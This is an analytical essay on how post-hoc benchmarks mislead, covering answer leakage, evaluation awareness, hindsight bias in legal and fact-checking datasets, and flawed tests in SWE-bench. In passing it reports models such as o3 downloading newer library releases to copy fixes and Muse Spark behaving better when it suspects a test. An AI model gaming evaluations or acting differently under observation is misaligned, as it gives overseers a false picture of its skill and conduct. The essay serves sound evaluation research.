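Programmers read documentation, search for error messages and study a project's past changes. An agent that cannot do these things has a handicap it would not have in a real job. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports contain links and images that an agent can't open without the web, but it bans web access on the grounds that the risk of leakage outweighs the loss.

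CAISI answers the objection by arguing that a programmer fixing a real bug cannot "peek ahead" at how somebody else fixed it. When a problem is still unsolved, even a programmer who is good at searching has no published fix to find. A score that depends on finding a published fix doesn't predict how well the model will do on unsolved problems.

Access changes the meaning of a score when it lets the agent reach answers from after the starting snapshot. The person who did the original work could use documentation, older changes and similar bugs in other projects, but not the merged fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) keeps the project's history up to the snapshot and removes everything later.

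Cursor instead hides the entire history until scoring, as does the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is simpler but also removes legitimate clues. For example, when a bug returns after an earlier repair, an older change may show how to fix it, and a programmer at the time could have read that change.

The web is harder to divide by date. Cursor's exception for library downloads could let a model download the answer, since CAISI caught o3 downloading a newer release of the library it was supposed to repair. CAIS blocks GitHub but warns that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes. Scores from closed tests may therefore still include some copied answers.

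Sometimes a published solution exists for a problem at work. A company that uses an old version of a library may want a later fix applied to it, and finding that fix is the right way to do the job. A buyer can include the share of such problems when calculating the expected success rate. Suppose that 5% of a company's bugs already have a public fix, that Opus 4.8 Max finds all of those fixes, and that the other bugs are about as hard as the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The expected success rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73, or 74%, rather than the 87% from the open test.

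### How an old task gives itself away

A model can also recognise from an old public task that it is being tested. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the version of jq installed in the test environment was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

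Wording can also reveal that a task is a test. One task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, asks for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and adds that the tester will grade the final message. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed three models transcripts of this task and asked whether they came from a benchmark or from real use. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the remark about grading as decisive evidence of a benchmark. GPT-5.4 classed the task as practical, on the grounds that real work also has review criteria.

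In the full study, twelve models were asked to tell 413 transcripts from tests apart from 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest release scored highest.

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. A model's answer also depends on which question it is asked. When asked about the motivation behind SWE-bench Verified and GDPval transcripts, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose a practical task over a measurement of performance, but when asked about their origin, it nearly always chose a benchmark. Li and colleagues also had to rely on public records of real use, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

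Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, measured how often Muse Spark mentioned, unprompted, that a scenario might be a test. Another model read Muse Spark's written reasoning during tests of its behaviour and flagged these mentions. The average rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had not discussed publicly. Meta suggests that Muse Spark may have learned about the public tests from its training data, or that the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic.

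The comparison involves few tests, and the public ones also differ from the internal ones in subject. Two versions of DeceptionBench, which asks models to deceive people, had rates of about 36% and account for much of the public average. Without them, the public average is 8.6%, though every public test had a higher rate than every internal one.

### What recognition does to a test of behaviour

A model that recognises a test can distort a measurement of its skill by searching for the answer, as in the jq case, or by deliberately doing badly, although recognising the test doesn't give it skills it lacks. Recognition can more easily change the model's behaviour, such as whether it admits that information is missing, follows its instructions or invents a source. A model that can do the right thing but often doesn't may do it more reliably when it suspects a test, which would lead an employer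 to overestimate how well it behaves.

Meta looked for this effect by comparing runs in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not. It found significant differences on three tests, all public, and in each case the suspicious runs looked better:

- On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, Muse Spark correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% otherwise.
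- On a test with missing images, it made up content in 14% of suspicious runs and 32% of the others.
- On IHEval, a test of which instructions a model should put first, it scored 0.87 when suspicious and 0.82 otherwise.

The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because a question with an obvious trap may both arouse suspicion and be easier to handle well. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 8.5% of the AbstentionBench runs, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the average by only about 2 points. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the comparison would count those runs as unsuspicious.

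*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in experiments on 37 open models that recognising a test and changing behaviour can diverge substantially, so a high detection score alone does not invalidate a test. Frequent recognition can still make the results unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

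Blocking the internet does not stop a model from recognising a test. Testers can remove some of the clues by installing software from the date of the snapshot and leaving out remarks about grading. But if the model knows later versions of a public project, as GPT-5.2 did in the `edit_only` task, testers cannot easily hide the project's age.

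## How hindsight shapes the choice and wording of tasks

Testers who know the answer when they choose the case, gather the material and word the instruction may help a model even if it has no access to the answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short accounts of historical events and clinical cases. One account described Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and listed four ways it could have ended. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of each ending. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying that one of the endings had happened, and for three of these groups that sentence was false.

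Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff ran six such experiments with 24 reported endings. Every ending seemed more likely to the students who had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

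Part of this rise could be reasonable, since someone who knows little about mountain warfare learns something from a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but the average rise was still 9.2 points. When students had to guess what uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7 points. A tester who has read the solution and tries to judge whether a newcomer could find it has much the same task as this last group.

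The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory gave this detail 5.8, those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1, and those who read no ending gave it 4.3. Anyone who assembles the material for a test task must judge relevance in the same way.

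Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same version on 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT's catalogue entry on replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The second failure may share its data with the Brazilian study, since both concerned depressive symptoms and their results are reported in almost the same words. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, and none of these experiments involved people writing test tasks.

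*Outcome bias*, a related error, is judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

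This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

Hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more likely once it is known, cannot easily explain the ratings of the heart operation, because the students knew the risk was 8% whichever version they read. Baron and Hershey expected hindsight bias and outcome bias to add up in real life, while Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch describe them as independent effects in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. In test design, hindsight bias distorts a tester's view of what a model could have known, and outcome bias distorts the choice of which past decisions to use as examples of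 good work. An editor who drops a poorly supported lead has decided well even if the lead later proves right, but a tester looking for examples of good editing is unlikely to choose that decision.

Contamination varies with a model's training data, but any help the tester has written into a task is available to every model that takes the test, even one trained only on texts from before the event.

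### From 400 contracts to 12

Suppose a reporter obtains 400 contracts from a city government and, after months of work, finds that one is fraudulent. The published story cites 12 contracts, the fraudulent one and 11 sound ones. A tester turns the story into a benchmark task by giving a model those 12 contracts and asking it to find the fraud.

Knowledge of the outcome can get into this task in three ways, the first of which is the choice of story. If all 400 contracts had been sound, the newspaper would probably have published nothing, and the tester would have had no story to use. Other records also leave out dead ends. SWE-bench, for example, excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix. Published medical cases and questions about past events also depend on what somebody thought worth recording once the outcome was known. A benchmark made only from successes cannot test whether a model would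 recognise that there is nothing to find.

The tester then supplies the material that proved relevant. The reporter had 400 contracts and did not know which ones mattered, but the model gets the 12 used in the story. The "oracle" setting of SWE-bench similarly supplies the files edited in the human fix.

The wording of a task can reveal part of the finding. Suppose a reporter uncovered a fraud involving a company that a city official secretly owned. A tester who knows this might ask the model to look for undisclosed links between suppliers and officials, even though the reporter may have started with only a suspicion that something was wrong. SWE-bench largely avoids this problem by using the original bug report as the task description.

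Suppose the model flags 90% of fraudulent contracts and 5% of sound ones. Narrowing the pile in the story from 400 contracts to 12, with one fraudulent contract in either case, raises the share of its flags that are right from about 4% to about 62%. Among the 12, it flags on average 0.9 fraudulent contracts and 11 × 0.05 = 0.55 sound ones, so the share is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55). Among the original 400, it flags on average the same 0.9 fraudulent contracts but 399 × 0.05, or about 20, sound ones.

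Dead ends lower the share further. Suppose that the reporter looked through five piles of 400 contracts, in five cities, and found fraud in only one of them:

| Contracts given to the model | Fraudulent | Sound contracts flagged, on average | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 in the published story | 1 | 0.55 | 62% |
| The reporter's original 400 | 1 | 20 | 4% |
| All five piles, including the four dead ends | 1 | 100 | 0.9% |

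The model is equally good at telling fraudulent contracts from sound ones in every row. It may also be useful in all of them, because checking 21 flagged contracts takes much less time than reading 400. But a newsroom that relied on the 62% figure would expect to check only one or two contracts, and might treat a flag as strong evidence against a company when it is very weak evidence.

For 62% of its flags to be right on the full pile, the model would have to flag only about one in 725 sound contracts. The 12-contract task cannot distinguish such a model from the one that flags 5% of sound contracts, because the model with the 5% rate still has a 57% chance of flagging none of the 11 sound contracts in the task.

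The calculation also assumes that the 11 sound contracts in the story resemble the 388 that the reporter left out. If the reporter cited them because they had looked suspicious at first, they are harder than average, and the benchmark will overestimate the model's false-alarm rate. If the reporter cited them as examples of normal business, the benchmark will underestimate that rate.

### Court decisions written up afterwards

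Court judgments usually set out the facts of a case before the ruling. Researchers have often given a model only the facts and asked it to predict who won. But the judge wrote the facts section after deciding the case, and could choose and phrase the facts to support the decision. For example, a statement that a worker "failed to establish" an allegation reads like a fact but reveals the result.

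In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Many of the others used information such as the judgment itself or the facts as the court had found them. That information becomes available only with the decision, so a person deciding whether to sue does not have it.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much such wording reveals in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, their models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts. The prompts for these summaries were meant to exclude the outcome, but at least one of two legal experts found wording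 that revealed it in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

The most informative experiments used a simple classifier that counts three-word phrases. It was not trained on web text, and no judgment supplied claims to both its training and test sets, so it could not have memorised the answers. A language model flagged 200 of the 5,000 most frequent phrases as likely to reveal the outcome, including "claimant failed to". Watson and colleagues then trained and tested the classifier with and without these phrases. They scored it by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights wins, losses and other outcomes equally.

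| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, without the 200 in the test | 60.85 |
| Neither trained nor tested on the 200 | 61.62 |

Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 on the same summaries. The classifier did better using only a list of giveaway phrases, so its score is little evidence of legal reasoning. Yet removing those phrases before training lowered its score by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text holds useful signals and that researchers can still use published judgments if they audit them.

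The small loss doesn't prove that the classifier would score 61.62 before a hearing. Other phrases may reveal the outcome more subtly, and removing phrases doesn't undo the judge's selection of facts. The list of 200 phrases is also unreliable. In a check on 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor on only 53% and with a PhD candidate on 67%, while the two people agreed with each other on 73%. Some phrases on the list may not reveal the outcome. For instance, the classifier treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a strong sign of a win, but the phrase is also part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages.

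A direct test would compare the judge's version of the facts with what the parties had before the ruling. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Legal Fact Prediction*, using 657 Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o predicted whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each claim. It was right 50.7% of the time when given the parties' evidence and 55.8% when given the facts the judge had established. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 50.8% to 56.4%.

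This gap of 5 or 6 points may understate the effect of hindsight. Liu and colleagues had no access to the original court files, so they extracted the lists of evidence from the final judgments and excluded cases where the judgment described the evidence too vaguely. Even the "evidence" in their experiment was therefore the judge's account of it. However, a judge's findings are also the result of work, such as deciding which of two conflicting documents to believe. A model that receives those findings has less to do, even if their wording reveals nothing about the ruling.

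Documents written before the decision would provide stronger evidence, but researchers can rarely get them. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when they used such documents instead of summaries of judgments. They point out that the earlier documents may also have lacked information that legitimately influenced the court, so the drop in performance is not necessarily all due to leakage.

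Sometimes the text of a task contains the answer. For *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) built tasks from the public court registries of five countries and tried to solve them with a program that only searches for the names of the possible answers. When the task was to sort Dutch court documents into two types, the program was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Ovcharov then masked those names and ran nine language models again. One model's score on the Dutch task fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed.

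Masking the answers also widened the gap between the best and worst models on all six tasks where Ovcharov tried it. The visible answers had raised scores and made weak models look almost as good as strong ones.

These six tasks require models to identify the type of court or document, which nobody needs to forecast. For the French outcome-prediction task, Ovcharov removed the ruling and gave the models only the facts. Seven of the models scored between 30% and 41%, and always choosing the most common of the seven outcomes would have scored 32%. The models saw at most 3,000 characters of the facts, and most of the cases came from France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, so the low scores do not show that ordinary lawsuits are unpredictable.

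### Forecasting a lawsuit from its record

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) went further towards reconstructing what a litigant could have known. The study collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in twelve US states. At each filing, its system estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the documents in the record at that point. The system never used the document that recorded the result, or anything filed on or after that document's date. It compared each case only with similar ones that were resolved before the new case began. The researchers trained the system on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

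These forecasts were correct 61% of the time. Always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would have been correct for 44% of the cases in the whole sample. When the system gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, 95–97% of those forecasts were correct, so its probabilities were a useful guide to when to trust it.

The sample includes the 34% of cases that ended in a settlement. A benchmark made from judgments leaves these out because a settled case has no ruling to predict. Asking a model "Who won?" also reveals that the parties did not settle, which neither side knew while the case was pending. Lera and colleagues point out that disputes with an uncertain result may be more likely to reach judgment, so judgments are not a random selection of lawsuits. A score on judged cases would not apply to all new cases, even if every document predated the ruling.

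Feng, Li and Ng (2026) find in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that most research on the subject still focuses on raising scores on standard datasets. Better methods do little to correct a score that depends on the judge's own account of the case.

### Fact-checks that supply their own evidence

Automated fact-checking systems typically take a claim, search for evidence and judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts it. Researchers often test them on claims that journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes have already checked. A search for one of these claims can return the journalists' published verdict and the reasons for it.

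Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, use the false claim that half a million sharks could die to make the Covid-19 vaccine to illustrate the problem. Before the fact-check, nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to. The journalists refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A system that finds their published article only has to read the answer, but a system checking a new claim of this kind would have to trace the false assumption itself.

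Glockner and colleagues examined 100 pieces of misinformation and set aside 25 that text-based systems could not be expected to handle, such as doctored images. For 49 of the remaining 75, journalists had to establish what the claim was based on before they could refute it. They found evidence that directly contradicted the claim, the kind automated systems look for, in only 20 cases. The sample is small, and assigning a claim to one method takes some judgment, but the difference between 49 and 20 is large.

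The researchers then reviewed 16 datasets against two requirements. The evidence had to be sufficient to refute the false claims, and it must not have leaked from an existing fact-check. Six datasets used false claims that somebody had generated or reworded for the purpose. The other ten used real misinformation, and all ten failed:

- Two had sufficient evidence, but it came from fact-checks.
- Five had kept the fact-checks out, but the remaining evidence was insufficient.
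- Three failed both requirements.

The two requirements conflict in practice because the fact-check is often the only document that establishes whether the claim is true. Glockner and colleagues also found that models trained on the large MultiFC dataset relied on the leaked evidence.

The choice of claims also distorts results. Fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct, so a system that rejected every claim would have been right about more than 90% of them. As with the 12 contracts, this success would disappear on a more ordinary mixture, such as all the factual statements in a day's political speeches.

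Newer datasets are designed to include only evidence that existed when the claim was made. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking websites and limits the search to pages dated before the claim. The date limit matters because a newspaper whose site is not excluded may repeat a fact-checker's finding. An earlier dataset, QuanTemp, excluded the fact-checking sites but not later pages on other sites.

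*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) shows how much evidence a strict dating rule removes. The study kept a piece of evidence only if it provably dated from no later than the claim. An archived copy from before the claim was enough, since it proved that the page already existed. A later copy left the page's date uncertain, because the page might have been online for years before anyone archived it. Only 45% of the 2,385 training claims kept any evidence, compared with 63% of the 410 development claims, which were more recent and whose evidence was easier to date.

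Some of the discarded pages probably existed in time but had no usable date. A lower score under this rule therefore reflects both the loss of hindsight and the loss of evidence that a fact-checker could have used, much as in the study of the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers kept the claims that had no evidence left. Removing them would have limited the test to claims that somebody had documented early, and journalists cannot choose which new rumours to check on that basis.

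## The published version as the answer key

Most professional tasks have several good answers. Two lawyers can draft different contracts that protect a client equally well, and two programmers can fix the same bug in different files. But a post-hoc benchmark usually bases its scoring on the one published version, even when the task is fairly chosen and neutrally worded.

Checks based on a single finished product can require its incidental details, such as a name the author happened to pick, and so fail good work that lacks them. They can also miss requirements the author took for granted. For example, programmers familiar with a project follow its conventions without writing tests for them, so a solution that ignores those conventions may pass.

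### A function name that the task never mentions

Contamination was only one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The other was an audit of the hidden tests.

One of the faulty items comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code stating what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the output to show something like `a : String`.

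The human programmer put part of the fix into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import near the top of their file. If no such function exists, Python stops with an error while loading the file and runs none of its tests. A model that fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name therefore scores zero, even though the issue never mentions the name. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove items of this kind from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI's screeners looked for them again in 2024, but both groups missed this one.

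A model can still pass by guessing or remembering the unstated name. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it because they knew such details. Overly strict tests therefore increase the effect of contamination on scores.

OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow" and tests that check functionality the task never asked for "wide". In an item from SymPy, an algebra library, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the hidden tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

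The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults.

That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. If nobody could pass those 82 without guessing or remembering hidden details, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

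### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter first examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

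These tasks had strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, or tests that checked too little. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. OpenAI says the strict tests arose because programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change.

Models' pass rates on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by then. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from tasks they considered broken. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests or to models copying published fixes, as Cursor found them doing on this benchmark.

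The engineers read the human fix before they judged a task. Hindsight bias could have made a required name or message seem more obvious to them than to a newcomer and caused them to miss some strict tests.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked for this effect in AI judges. Their two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task and its tests but not the human fix. Each judge decided whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and a task counted as too strict only if both answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, they caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

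Showing the judges the human fix changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while repeating the original run changed 6. Seeing the fix therefore had no measurable effect on the verdicts, although it made the two judges agree more often. People may react differently. The judges also saw the tests in both conditions, and tests can reveal part of the answer, for example through a name like `get_annotation`.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged Django task, the issue's only stated requirement is that a date field stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns what the user typed fails, even though the field already does that with other invalid dates.

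Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 leaderboard entries, of which 61% now passed. Weaker tests let more solutions through even when the originals were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had faulted, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. Counting all the newly passing solutions on flagged tasks would raise the entries' scores by 7 to 12 points. This is an upper limit because a solution may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

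### Work that passes the tests but not a review

Code can also pass a project's tests even though its maintainers would reject it. METR, a nonprofit, measured this in March 2026 by having four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or send it back.

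The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged, without knowing that these fixes had been merged. They accepted only 68%, so a published fix is an uncertain standard even for the people who maintain the code.

METR treats that shortfall as noise in the reviews and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. Acceptance was on average 34.9 points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply an average automated score of about 57.6%, with acceptance at about 22.7% before the adjustment and 33.4% after it.

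The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews, and METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug, both problems the tests were supposed to detect.

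METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on each submission. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

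METR did not tell maintainers who wrote each change, although they might have recognised a merged fix or an AI's style. The precaution was worthwhile. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they were to accept human and AI changes that passed the same automatic checks. For rewrites that leave the code's behaviour unchanged, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing.

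*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) tested for errors without relying on maintainers' taste. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. The study ran all the developers' tests on 877 AI changes that had passed and found that 68 were faulty. It also generated new tests to compare each change with the human fix, and 260 of the changes behaved differently. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51, even with the human fix to compare them against.

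Adding tests can bring back the opposite error of rejecting correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used the human fixes to help strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove some of their new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the human fix. The revised set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed.

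A score combines both errors. Suppose that a model does acceptable work on a share *p* of the tasks, and that the tests wrongly fail a share *r* of its acceptable work and wrongly pass a share *a* of the rest. Then

score = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

If the tests reject no acceptable work (*r* = 0), METR's averages imply that they pass about 36% of unacceptable work (*a*). If *r* were 10% and *a* stayed at 36%, a model that does acceptable work on a third of the tasks would score 54%, about 21 points too high, and one that does so on 95% would score 87%, about 8 points too low. The errors would cancel for a model that does acceptable work on 78% of the tasks. A real 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 5.4 points. In practice, *r* and *a* vary by model. For instance, a model that remembers the human fixes will fail a strict test less often.

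### Why METR found 1 issue in 27

In its main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. Only one of the issues (3.7%) had a change that the tests rejected but a maintainer would merge. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4% on the same benchmark, but the two organisations looked at different tasks.

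| Study of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks | How the study chose them | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 59.4% |
| METR | 27 | Left over from a pilot and a later check | 3.7% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | The whole benchmark | 23% |

Models keep failing tasks with unfair tests, so OpenAI's selection was bound to contain many of these tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that a sample chosen this way helps to explain how tests go wrong but cannot show how common the problem is across the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu found that the problem was much more common in harder tasks. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries solved.

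METR did not pick its 27 issues at random either. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a test would reject correct solutions, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the particular change that had failed. METR would not count bad code that failed an unfair test as a wrongful rejection, so its rate would probably have been lower than OpenAI's even on identical tasks.

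### Blind comparison by experts

Testers can also compare a model's work with the finished product instead of using that product as an answer key. OpenAI's GDPval does this for tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation read the request and its files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, so the human version can lose (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Because the human version now wins so few comparisons, testers will need stronger work to compare against if they want to tell the best models apart.

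The experts aren't told which answer is the published one, though the style may reveal it. Claude's answers were often in the first person, and Grok's sometimes included the name Grok.

Task writers know the answer. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that they also produced the human versions, so their instructions could reflect what they had learned while doing the work. In one experiment, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average by removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem.

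Experts also disagree about quality. Two graders of the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing "better" or "worse" at random would produce 50% agreement. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they judged its version better in 23% of cases. Their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's, so work that loses a comparison may still be usable.

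Averaging over many graders reduces the noise but takes a lot of their time. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Its automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, and less often when grading OpenAI's stronger models.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into separate requirements that the grader marks as met or not met, which makes graders far more consistent. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, three experts who did not know which model had produced the work agreed on 99.8% of their verdicts.

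That figure shows that the requirements were clear, but not that they were the right ones. Much of the disagreement is instead about how to write the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders each wrote their own rubric for business cases before seeing the automated one, and they often gave different partial credit to the same answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a fixed list also encourages graders to ignore anything not on it.

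The person who writes the rubric often knows the finished version, as GDPval's task writers did. An expert who simply lists the features of that version repeats the `get_annotation` mistake in prose. For legal answers, *SoK* (2026) proposes separate routes to full credit for alternative solutions. It also proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decisions, so that a candidate who departs from the expected solution early on does not keep losing marks for it.

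Evaluators can also write a rubric without a finished version. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a language model draft the requirements, then check them against sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. They drop any requirement that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's do. This avoids relying on the published answer but assumes the strong model's answers are better. An unusual solution that neither model would produce could still lose marks.

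### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests check what the finished product does, not how its author built it. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), an AI agent opens a repaired web application in a browser, as a user would, so the result does not depend on function names in the code. The agent checks that the bug is gone and that other features still work.

All 200 bugs in the benchmark come from merged pull requests, so its makers know the published fix for each one. They used these fixes to check the browser tests, which accepted the fixed versions and rejected the buggy ones more than 99% of the time. Those results do not show whether the tests would accept a correct repair that works differently from the published fix.

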